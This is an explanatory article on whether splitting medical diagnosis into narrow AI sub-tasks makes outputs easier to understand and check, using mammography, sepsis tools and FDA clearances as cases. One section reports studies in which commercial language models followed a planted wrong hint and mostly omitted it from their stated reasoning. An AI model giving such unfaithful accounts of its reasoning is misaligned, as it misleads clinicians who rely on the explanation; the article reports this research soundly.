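# Medical AI built for single clinical decisions: does splitting up a diagnosis make the tool easier to understand and check?

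## What does it mean to split a diagnosis into sub-tasks?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that computes something clinically useful from patient data, such as an X-ray image, a heart tracing or a health record. Most of it learns from past examples. Some tools produce a diagnosis, but many do a smaller job, such as marking a suspicious spot, measuring an organ, or flagging a scan that a doctor may have misread as normal. Each of these smaller jobs is a clinical sub-task, a single diagnostic step that a hospital can give to a tool separately from the rest. In end-to-end diagnosis, by contrast, one model goes from the raw data to the name of a disease without producing any intermediate result that a person could inspect.

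People often defend the narrower design because a small output is easier to understand and check. Whether this is true depends on what "splitting" means, because developers split a diagnosis in at least three different places, with different benefits. Breast cancer screening is a good example of these differences because radiologists already work through that diagnosis in named steps.

### One mammogram, from image to biopsy

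A woman without symptoms has a screening mammogram, an X-ray of each breast from two angles. A radiologist finds a small dense spot and describes it using BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary from the American College of Radiology (ACR) that many radiologists use. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists terms for a mass's shape (oval, lobulated, round or irregular), margin (circumscribed, obscured, indistinct or spiculated) and density. Suppose the radiologist picks irregular, spiculated (meaning that lines radiate from the mass) and high density. These are intermediate findings between the raw image and the diagnosis, in terms that clinicians already use.

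Then she assigns a category, which links a likelihood of cancer to an action. Category 3, "probably benign", covers likelihoods up to 2% and leads to follow-up imaging after six months. Category 4 covers likelihoods above 2% and below 95%, category 5 covers 95% and above, and both call for a tissue sample, or biopsy. Category 0 means that the images are inconclusive and the woman should come back for more, which is called a recall. At the hospital she has further X-ray views, perhaps an ultrasound, and a biopsy if the finding still looks suspicious. The diagnosis comes only after a pathologist has examined the tissue.

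Most women go no further than the screening examination. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Radiologists recalled 3,540 women, of whom 1,372 had a biopsy and 698 had cancer.

The steps are conventions, and they change. In its latest revision, the ACR dropped "microlobulated" from the list of margin terms and told radiologists to call such a margin "indistinct" (ACR, 2025). A tool that outputs margin terms needs relabelling when those terms change.

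An end-to-end model skips all of this. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Early Detection on Screening Mammography* (2017) describes a classifier of whole mammograms whose developers needed outlines of individual lesions only in the initial stage of training. After that, one label per image was enough: cancer or no cancer. The attraction is practical, because outlines are rare. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) took the approach to over 200,000 examinations and reached an AUC of 0.895 in predicting whether a breast contained cancer. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case with the disease above a random case without it; 0.5 is a coin toss.)

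A radiologist who receives such a score cannot tell from it which spot it refers to or what is wrong with the margin. She can still average it with her own estimate, and in the 2019 work the average was more accurate than either alone. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) also object on practical grounds that every lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy goes to biopsy anyway, so scores of 5% and 95% lead to the same next step. This objection applies to a lesion already under examination, but at the screening stage a score alone can still help to decide who comes back.

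### Three places to make the split

The most obvious place to split a diagnosis is the workflow, where the tool does one step and people do the others. For example, software marks a spot on a mammogram, and a radiologist describes the spot, assigns the category and decides on recall. The network behind the mark may be as opaque as any end-to-end classifier, but people have less to understand because the mark only means "look here", a statement at a low semantic level, close to what a person can see in the image. The split doesn't help when the tool misses a cancer, because the radiologist then has no mark to examine.

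A developer can also put the split inside the model, so that the software outputs findings first and computes the diagnosis from them. The strict form is called a concept bottleneck model. IAIA-BL, built by Barnett and colleagues, works in much this way on masses that a radiologist has already located. A network compares patches of the image with stored examples of margins and produces three scores, for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated. The system then computes a probability of malignancy from these scores alone, by multiplying the circumscribed score by −16, the indistinct score by −10 and the spiculated score by +6, adding the results and rescaling the sum.

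A radiologist can dispute the negative weight that IAIA-BL gives to "indistinct", which would be impossible with a network that outputs only "cancer". The negative weight means that a high indistinct score counts towards benign. Yet ACR orders its terms from least to most suspicious where practical, and "indistinct" comes right before "spiculated". *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) also reports a result that points the other way from IAIA-BL. Removing the descriptor "indistinct" from one malignant case lowered its model's predicted probability of malignancy by 0.744, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't refute either model, because it is a single case from another imaging method and the weights in IAIA-BL only have meaning relative to each other.

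Splitting a diagnosis into sub-tasks still exposes only part of how the tool reaches its answer. IAIA-BL helps by displaying the stored examples that matched, but the match depends on features that are still numbers inside a network. A visible step may also contribute little to the prediction. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) presents models that estimate eight radiologist-defined attributes of a lung nodule and predict malignancy from those attributes plus the nodule's size. These models separated malignant from benign nodules about as well as size alone did.

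The newest place for the split is generated text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out a series of steps before the answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought. The result resembles a radiologist's reasoning: a mass, a spiculated margin, hence suspicion. It may nevertheless neither limit what a clinician has to understand nor expose how the answer came about. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept such steps as a faithful explanation only if altering a step would matter, the answer depends on the steps, they leave out nothing important and the reasoning is sound. In their sample, 14 of 35 medical papers rested central claims on written steps as a window into the model. (A language model did the sorting, so the count is rough.)

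In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning steps that models state actually drive their answers. They gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then removed the material behind one stated step at a time and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Exam questions contain many clues, which could explain this, since the right answer can survive the loss of any one. The second result is harder to reconcile with accurate explanations. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option, the models picked that option in 74% to 85% of runs. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. The study is small, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large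 language models* (2026) points out that it covers only multiple-choice questions. Still, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports something similar for clinical decision support, where 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings that models cited as reasons actually drove the answer.

Other evidence shows that written steps do sometimes drive the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail, such as the severity or location of a finding, in the reasoning that two medical image-and-text models had written, and let each model continue from the altered text. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible items for one model (LLaVA-Med) and 61.6% for the other (MedGemma). When they presented the same edit as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Whether a step appears to matter therefore depends a good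 deal on how it is tested. An answer with several supports may stay the same when one step is deleted, because it doesn't need that step, but still change when the step is contradicted. The answers were least likely to follow swaps of left and right, which is a concern in radiology. A clinician looking at a single case also cannot tell from the text whether the written steps drove the answer.

### Understanding an output and checking it

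Interpretability means understanding how a tool produced an output, while checkability means being able to tell whether that output is right, using the evidence at hand and in the time available.

*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several things people may want from interpretability. Model transparency concerns how a model produces its outputs. Others concern where the decisive feature lies in the image, whether a person can recognise it, and what physical thing it corresponds to. Another, actionability, includes whether anyone could prove the output wrong. The paper's worked example on breast cancer lists location, recognisable features and a link to the BI-RADS terms as needs, but not transparency. That seems about right for a radiologist during a working day.

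A step in a diagnosis can be easy to check without being easy to understand, and vice versa. A radiologist can judge a marked spot within moments, no matter how hard it is to understand the network that marked it. IAIA-BL's last step is a sum that anyone can follow, but only a biopsy can settle whether the mass is malignant.

Correct outputs also don't show how a tool reached them. Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with an ordinary network that classified margins about as well (AUC 0.951 for IAIA-BL and 0.947 for the ordinary network). Heat maps showed that only 45% to 53% of the image area that most influenced the ordinary network was inside the lesion, compared with 94% for IAIA-BL. Heat maps of this kind are approximations, so the gap may be somewhat off. But a radiologist who checked the ordinary network's answers one at a time would have found little wrong, and would have had no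 warning that it might rely on surrounding tissue, which could look different in another hospital's patients. Clinicians mostly need checkability, but whoever decides whether to install the tool also needs some interpretability or, failing that, tallied results from a great many cases.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have breast cancer, and an invented tool that flags 551 of them.

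| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| No flag | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the tool flags: 54 of 60, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it leaves alone: 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be cancer: 54 of 551, or 9.8%.
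- False omission rate is the share of unflagged women who have cancer after all: 6 of 9,449, or 0.06%.

Nine flags in ten are false alarms, from a tool that most people would call good. The reason is the size of the two groups. There are 166 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so 5% of the healthy group far outnumbers 90% of the sick one. For half its flags to be right, the tool could afford only 54 false alarms, which means a specificity of about 99.5%. Now move the same tool to a clinic where 5,000 of 10,000 women have cancer. It raises 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, and its positive predictive value is 95%, with no change to the software. In general, with prevalence *p* (the share of people who have the disease):

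positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Similarly, the false omission rate looks better when a disease is rare. A tool that never flagged anybody would have a rate of 0.6% here, so that is the baseline for judging 0.06%. The developer can also change the operating point, the score above which the tool raises a flag. Lowering it means the tool misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms.

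The same arithmetic applies to human readers. In the Dutch data of Coolen and colleagues, about one in five recalled women had cancer, as did about one in two of those who had a biopsy. Each step leaves a group in which the disease is more common, so the meaning of a tool's flags depends on the step at which it works.

### How anyone knows which readings were wrong

Filling in the invented table requires knowing who the 60 women are. The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth. For a woman who has a biopsy, it is the pathologist's result. Women with a normal reading get no biopsy, so researchers wait to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a screen that was read as normal. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers, while the whole programme found 704 cancers through screening.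 That makes 866 cancers in total, of which the programme found 81%, and this percentage is its sensitivity.

That calculation overcounts misses because it treats every interval cancer as one. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a study from the Australian programme, notes that some cancers develop after the screen and leave no sign on it, so each case needs review. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier images to readers who knew that cancer had later been found.

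The reference standard also changes with the sub-task, and it can be less reliable for a description that is quick to check than for a diagnosis that needs a biopsy to confirm. Barnett and colleagues used pathology as the standard for malignancy, but one radiologist's label as the standard for the margin. In earlier studies they cite, radiologists agreed only moderately on such labels (kappa values from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

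Many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram, because single readers miss cancers. In the programmes described here, neither reader relies on the other's verdict. Martiniussen and colleagues analysed data from 487,118 women in the Norwegian programme and found that one of the two readers had scored the case as normal in 23% of the cancers that screening detected. Programmes handle disagreements differently. The Dutch region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, and the second reader's flags led to 612 more recalls and the detection of 82 more cancers. Elsewhere the case goes to arbitration, which is a further human decision. In Australia a third, highly experienced reader decides, while in Norway the two readers confer and consult a third if they cannot agree.

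Arbitration spares many women a recall. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that 815 women had conflicting readings over two years at one British unit. The unit recalled 312 of them and found cancer in 40. Arbitration also misses some cancers. In Norway, 117 of the 911 interval cancers occurred in women whose mammograms had looked suspicious to at least one reader before the readers conferred and cleared them. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women cleared this way as for women whose mammograms both readers had initially scored as normal.

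## Why are most clinical AI tools built to help with one decision?

Developers first tried to automate the whole diagnosis. In the early 1970s Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began work on INTERNIST-1, a program for all of general internal medicine. A physician would enter everything known about a patient, and the program would work towards one or more diagnoses. Miller (2010), who joined the project as a medical student, recounts in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the first version reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and a finding that no disease explained could stop it from reaching an answer.

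After a year the team switched to a hand-built catalogue of diseases. Adding one disease took two to four weeks of full-time reading and produced a list of about 85 findings, each with two numbers. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, much like a positive predictive value. "Frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding, which is its sensitivity. For alcoholic hepatitis, fever had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the condition have a fever, but fever is too common in other people to suggest this diagnosis.

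MYCIN, the other famous program of the period, covered a narrower range of diseases. It dealt with infectious diseases, at first mainly bacteria in the blood, according to *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications*. But it still handled several steps, from diagnosis to choosing a treatment.

INTERNIST-1 performed impressively, in Miller's judgement, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but it could not adequately represent how severe an illness was or how it unfolded. In the program, appendicitis, with pain that moves from the navel to the lower right within hours, was almost indistinguishable from Crohn's disease with years of pain in the same places. Each case also took 60 to 90 minutes of a physician's time, and running one required an account on a research computer at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987),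 a commentary in the same journal, found that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) described a model in which the program takes in a whole case and returns the answer. They believed that early developers' commitment to this model had contributed to physicians' reluctance to use the programs.

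As Miller later explained the argument, few physicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. They get stuck on one part of it, perhaps because they can't recall which diseases combine a fever with a heart murmur, or don't know what to check next. To help with that one part, a full computer consultation requires an hour of typing and repeats all the work they could do themselves.

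Miller and his colleagues therefore turned the catalogue into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of functions that each answered a different kind of question. A physician could ask which findings would best confirm suspected lupus. She could enter four findings (fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count) and get 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining ranked first. Or she could propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those nobody had looked for yet. This last function is the closest to a modern checking tool, because the physician commits to an answer before the software contributes anything.

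A company began selling QMR in the 1990s, but sales faltered and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspects poor training, since even capable physicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. Data entry may have been another obstacle, because physicians still had to describe the patient to the program even when they wanted help with only one question. Miller says a QMR query took seconds to a few minutes, but an advocate of the rival program Isabel recalled in an interview with PSNet, a patient-safety site, that systems of that generation often needed 20 to 40 minutes of input.

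### What a developer gains from a single step

Training data are easier to get for some small tasks. In April 2026 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cleared GE HealthCare software for checking the placement of feeding tubes. It was one of 27 AI devices cleared that month, according to *April 2026* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. To label an image for such a task, someone marks where the tube ends. A label for a full diagnosis would have to record everything that was wrong with the patient, including conditions nobody tested for. Myers met a version of this problem when Pople wanted to add timing and severity to the catalogue. Published case series rarely recorded either consistently, and Myers, who had already put in ten years, said he did not have another "person-century" of work left in him.

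Mammography is an important exception to the argument from labels, though, because diagnoses are easier to get there than outlines of lesions, which are scarce. Scarce labels better explain why a tool covers one disease or a handful of findings than why it stops short of a diagnosis.

It is also easier to find out whether a single step helps. Bayesian Health received clearance in the same month for a device that flags possible sepsis, which is organ failure set off by an infection. A hospital can compare the time of each flag with the time of the first antibiotic order. A whole diagnosis may take weeks of tests and trial treatments, and if the patient does better, it is hard to know how much the software helped. But the easier measurement can stop too early, because a flag that comes two hours sooner doesn't help the patient if nobody acts on it.

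A tool built for one decision can also be easier to fit into a clinician's work. Anumana's program for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart, analyses an electrocardiogram and notifies a clinician if the tracing looks suspicious. The tracing is already digital, so nobody has to type in a case as INTERNIST-1's users did. Miller and colleagues (2005) described the design of software for medical orders as a search for "breakpoints", the moments in a clinician's work when advice can be given. Radiology has an obvious breakpoint after the scanner produces the image and before the radiologist signs the report.

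Regulators also approve each tool for a stated use. Automated Imaging Diagnostics won authorisation in April 2026 for "neuropacs", which uses brain scans to help tell Parkinson's disease from disorders that resemble it, and the FDA created a new product code for that purpose. Dental software from 3Shape got another new code because it analyses scans of the surfaces inside the mouth, while the existing codes covered X-rays and CT. A company that has to prove each claim has a reason to start with a narrow one. Some codes are broader, though. Innolitics found that six of the month's devices shared one code for automated image processing, with uses ranging from dental X-rays to follicle scans.

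Payment can also be tied to a particular product and use. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, lists among its achievements an NTAP, an extra sum that Medicare pays hospitals for using a specified new technology. This example doesn't show that payment rules determine what companies build.

Finally, the physician is responsible for the diagnosis whatever the software does. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes AI as an "informant, not arbiter", because a physician starts gathering information about a patient before either of them speaks, and much of it never reaches a computer. It also claims that no technical advance could fully close the gap between population data and the individual patient, which is much bolder than its description of present practice. Developers are still working on AI for the whole process. *DxDirector* presents a language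 model meant to lead the diagnostic process from the first vague complaint to the end, but it too describes language models in real-world diagnosis as limited to being physicians' tools.

### A sepsis score that arrived too late

The Epic Sepsis Module, part of a widely used health records system, is aimed at the last step. It computes a sepsis risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the module.

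The clinicians mostly ignored the tool. An emergency physician said she would make diagnoses three to four hours later if she followed it, because the score depends on measurements that don't exist when a patient arrives. Sometimes the alert came just after she had diagnosed sepsis and started treatment, and the hospital still required someone to respond to it. The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 87%, apparently meaning that 87% of alerts were wrong (a positive predictive value of 13%). The explanation of the score was so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. The score also came with no recommended next step. One participant doubted that a risk of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but would have welcomed a simple prompt to consider sepsis.

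Zhang and colleagues concluded that the module intervened too late, giving its own answer to the one decision the physician felt was hers to make. They built a prototype called SepsisLab to help earlier, while she is still forming hypotheses and ordering tests. It predicts the risk of sepsis four hours ahead, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests up to five lab tests that would reduce the uncertainty.

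To suggest a test, the software draws many plausible values for every missing result, runs its prediction model on each combination, and takes the spread of the predictions as the current uncertainty, *U*. It then treats the result of test *i* as known, trying 500 possible values and averaging the spread that remains, *U*ᵢ. It suggests the test with the largest reduction, *U* − *U*ᵢ. On records from intensive care, the model reached an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 when the algorithm could pick 9.6% of them, and 0.90 with all of them. A small share of the results therefore gave most of the improvement, but these figures don't show whether physicians would have ordered the same tests unprompted.

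The clinical evaluation involved only the same six clinicians, all from one hospital, who each spent about half an hour with the prototype and ten past cases. All six liked the test suggestions, and one said he would simply order certain labs if the model needed them. But the design was a response to their own complaints, they treated no patients with it, and nobody measured whether their diagnoses became faster or more accurate.

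I would also hesitate to credit the shift to earlier steps with all of their enthusiasm.

SepsisLab changed several things at once. The forecast came earlier, the explanation was in plain view, and the tests were new. It still displayed a sepsis risk score, and physicians who ignored a late and inaccurate score might have welcomed a better one. However, one of the six physicians doubted that better predictions would help without better explanations.

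A later system for choosing tests, described in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), had a somewhat larger evaluation that also relied on reviewers' judgment. Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed simulated cases and found 94.5% of 450 test decisions clinically reasonable, though a reasonable test can still be unnecessary.

### How many devices there are

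The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). At the end of March, radiology accounted for 1,164 of 1,524 devices, or 76%, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Radiology's share of new devices varies widely, and Innolitics put it at 79% in March and 56% in April.

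These numbers count authorisations rather than tools in daily use, and not every entry helps with a diagnosis (April's batch included a prosthetic system). The numbers also depend partly on how narrow each product is. Harrison.ai holds nine clearances that together cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, so a company planning one broad product can have many entries on the list.

### Did regulation make the tools narrow?

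Harrison.ai thinks FDA review has led companies to make narrower tools, at least for the United States. In an October 2025 petition to the agency, it claimed that manufacturers often cut down their products for the American market and seek clearance only for particular types of scan and narrowly defined tasks, as Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The company asked the FDA to let makers with an earlier clearance skip some further reviews, but the agency refused in April 2026.

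The company's best evidence is its own product range. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* contrasts Harrison.ai's 13 cleared indications in the United States with its software available elsewhere, which evaluates more than 100 findings at once. Harrison.ai would save money if the FDA required less, so its account of the motives deserves some suspicion. Still, the difference is hard to explain by technology or by what radiologists can use, since customers in other countries are buying the broader product.

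Other parts of the case are weaker. According to an FDA letter cited by Harrison.ai, every application under one product code for detection and diagnosis software went on hold over several years, mostly because of deficiencies in performance testing. The company infers that the FDA expects too much, but the holds could also be explained by poor evidence in the applications. It is also unclear how often companies narrow a product in response to FDA feedback, because the agency does not systematically track this, as Harrison.ai itself complains.

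Even if the petition is right, it explains only one kind of narrowness. Software that looks for 100 findings on a chest X-ray covers many diseases, but it still performs one step on one type of image, and the physician must work out what is wrong with the patient. Regulation can plausibly explain the drop from 100 findings to 13, but it does not explain well why developers stopped building oracles. According to Miller, QMR replaced INTERNIST-1 because consultations took too long, access was difficult, and INTERNIST-1 was based on a mistaken idea of what physicians needed.

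### The cost of many narrow tools

A hospital that wants help with 13 findings may have to buy several products, connect each to its systems, and check each on the hospital's own patients. After every software update, the hospital has to ask again whether the updated product works for those patients.

False alarms add up too. Suppose a hospital runs ten tools on the same healthy patient, each with a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Merging the tools into one product doesn't remove the problem. If a product checks for 100 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, the chance is 63%. Real errors overlap, which lowers both figures, but an emergency physician in the sepsis study already reported more than 20 interruptions an hour.

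What narrow tools leave unchecked is harder to notice than what they flag. Software that confirms the position of a feeding tube reports nothing about a tumour in the same image, and a busy reader may take the absence of a flag as reassurance about the whole scan. Separate tools also don't combine their results. A patient with a suspicious heart tracing, an odd blood count and a shadow on the lung might get three flags from three companies' software, even though one disease could explain all three findings. INTERNIST-1 tried to find such shared explanations, though slowly. With today's narrow tools, that task falls entirely to the physician.

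## Why should a simpler output be easier for a clinician to check?

Narrow tools leave the physician to put the diagnosis together herself. In return, she is supposed to get outputs she can check, because a simple output stays close to what she can see in the image or tracing.

In the 1990s, computer scientists built programs to search picture collections by visual content, but users were often disappointed. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) attributed most of the disappointment to a failure to recognise the "semantic gap", the mismatch between the information a computer can extract from an image and what the image means to a particular user in a particular situation. For example, a program can separate outdoor scenes from other pictures quite well by grouping images with similar shades of blue at the top, but nothing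 in the program represents a sky.

The gap is usually smaller when the images vary little and in predictable ways, as with mammograms, which all show the same organ from the same few angles. But software that describes a mammogram well may still describe the breast badly, because different objects can look identical in a flat picture. Smeulders and colleagues call this the sensory gap. Radiologists order extra views partly for this reason, since normal tissue that overlaps in one view can look like a mass.

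### From a marked spot to a five-year risk

The semantic level of an output is how far it is from what a person can see in the data. The table ranks six outputs that software could produce from one mammogram, starting with the lowest level.

| Output | What would show it wrong | Who has that evidence, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A marked spot | Nothing suspicious at that place | The radiologist, within seconds |
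| A size, such as 14 mm | A different length when measured by hand | The radiologist, within a minute |
| A margin, such as "spiculated" | An edge that looks different | The radiologist, at once, though colleagues may disagree |
| A category, such as BI-RADS 4 | Features that belong in another category, or a cancer rate outside the stated range | The radiologist for the features, the programme's records for the rate |
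| A diagnosis of cancer | A tissue sample | The pathologist, days later |
| A five-year risk of cancer | Too many or too few cancers among women with the same score | Whoever keeps the cancer records, after five years |

Further down the table, checking gets slower and depends more on other people, but it doesn't get steadily harder. A diagnosis of cancer is further from the image than a category is, yet one biopsy will usually settle it. Category 4 covers such a wide range of likelihoods that no biopsy result can refute it for a single patient. The radiologist can check whether a category fits the shape, margin and density she sees, but only a large number of past cases can show whether masses with those features have the likelihood of cancer that the category implies.

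Even a single feature, such as a margin, can be hard to check, because radiologists often disagree on how to describe it. If a tool labels a margin "indistinct" and the radiologist would have chosen "spiculated", looking at the image again may not settle which label is right.

The absence of a mark is also much harder to check than a mark. The radiologist has to search the whole image to confirm that there is nothing to find, as she would have done without the tool.

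### What a clinician needs in order to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to explain when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding a way from the entrance to the exit can take a long search, but if software draws a path, a person can check it with less effort by following it to see whether it runs through a wall. If it does, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution.

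For a clinician to check an output in the same way, four conditions have to hold:

- The evidence is visible to her.
- She is competent to judge it.
- She has time to look.
- The truth does not depend on a later test.

Fok and Weld cite a similar list from psychologists who studied how groups solve problems. That list adds a shared vocabulary, which BI-RADS provides in breast imaging, and requires the person with the right answer to be motivated to demonstrate it. Motivation also matters for checking, since a clinician who has found a tool right a hundred times in a row has less reason to look closely at its next output.

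Two tools can produce the same kind of output, at the same semantic level, but differ in whether they show evidence a clinician can check. One example is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Some software outlines the chamber on an ultrasound when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, and calculates the two volumes. If these are 120 ml and 60 ml, the ejection fraction is 50%. If the second outline is too wide and gives 72 ml, the result drops to 40%, but a cardiologist can see the error and redraw the outline. Other software estimates the ejection fraction directly, without measuring volumes, as an experienced clinician might by eye. Szabo, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*, describe this approach as more controversial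 because a clinician who doubts the result has no outline to revise.

Whether a clinician can check an output depends on the clinician's expertise. A breast radiologist can judge a margin, but the family doctor who receives her report probably can't. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) similarly treat transparency as a relationship between a model and its user. Developers rarely test how well their designs suit the reader. Of the 68 studies of transparent models for medical images that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only three involved an evaluation with end users.

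Some experimental evidence supports putting so much weight on checking. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better when the person saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. The one medical task on the list, choosing a treatment for sepsis, was among the failures.

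### When a less accurate tool ends with fewer errors

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician catches and corrects a share *d* of these errors, but she also wrongly overrules a share *r* of the correct outputs. Then:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

Compare two invented tools. One outputs a diagnosis and is wrong in 8% of cases, but its errors are hard to see, so the clinician catches only 20% of them. The other outputs a finding and is wrong in 12% of cases, and she catches 70% of its errors. She wrongly overrules 3% of the correct outputs of both. Out of 1,000 cases:

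| | Diagnosis | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 80 | 120 |
| Errors the clinician catches | 16 | 84 |
| Errors that remain | 64 | 36 |
| Correct outputs she overrules | 28 | 26 |
| Final errors | 92 | 62 |

After the clinician's review, the final error is 6.2% for the less accurate tool and 9.2% for the more accurate one, the diagnosis tool. Her review makes the diagnosis tool's results worse, since it would have made only 80 errors alone. To improve its results, she would have to catch more than about 35% of its errors.

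The result depends heavily on *d*. If she caught less than about 46% of the errors in the finding, the diagnosis tool would do better. It would also do better if she still caught 70% of the errors in the finding but more than about 57% of those in the diagnosis. If she caught the same share of both, the diagnosis tool would do better unless that share was above 97%. So the argument for the simpler output requires clinicians to be much better at spotting its errors than errors in a diagnosis. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether they are, because the FDA has pointed out that even radiologists cannot always see a tool's errors.

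Catching an error also doesn't always correct it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know whether the AI is right, and when it is wrong they classify the image themselves. With the AI's help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Blake rejects all of the AI's errors but still gets 45% of the images wrong. A radiologist who rejects a false mark has corrected the error, but one who rejects a measurement still has to measure the mass herself.

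The comparison is also weak because the two final error rates count different things. A wrong diagnosis may mean a missed cancer, while a wrong finding may have no consequences. The clinician also has to get from the finding to a diagnosis, and can make mistakes in doing so. Suppose she reaches the wrong diagnosis in half the cases where the finding is wrong and in 4% of those where it is right. The diagnostic error rate is then 0.062 × 0.5 + 0.938 × 0.04, or about 6.9%, which is still lower than 9.2%. But if she reaches the wrong diagnosis in 7% of the cases with a correct finding, the total is 9.7%, which is higher than 9.2%.

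Even then, a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy each count as one error. Anyone comparing real tools would have to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer.

### Narrow tools that nobody can check by eye

Clairity (2026), a company in Boston, sells software that uses only a woman's screening mammogram to compute her risk of developing breast cancer within five years. The tool is very narrow, since it takes one type of image and produces a single number. The company describes this score as "interpretable", and it is easy to read, but a radiologist who has just read the mammogram as normal has no visible abnormality to check it against.

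She could compare the score with the woman's family history or genetic tests, but a mismatch wouldn't show that the score was wrong, because the company promotes the software as a way to find women those methods miss.

A clinician also can't check the score by waiting to see whether the patient develops cancer, because a risk score of 2% could be right whether or not she does. If 1,000 women each have a true five-year risk of 1.7%, 17 on average will develop cancer in that time, but chance alone could easily make it 10 or 24. So even a clinic that followed all 1,000 women for five years couldn't reliably tell a risk of 1.7% from one of 1.2%.

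The number has consequences long before then. Clairity (2026) announced in April that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, had added AI-based risk assessment to its screening guidelines. The guidelines now count a five-year risk of 1.7% or more as increased, and link it to recommendations for extra imaging and for considering ways to lower the risk. These measures also make it harder to check the number against outcomes, since extra imaging may bring some diagnoses forward into the five years and preventive treatment may avert others. Judy Garber of the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, quoted in PhillyVoice's *New AI tool that predicts 5-year breast cancer risk should be available* (2026), welcomed such tools but called continued research and real-world evaluation "essential".

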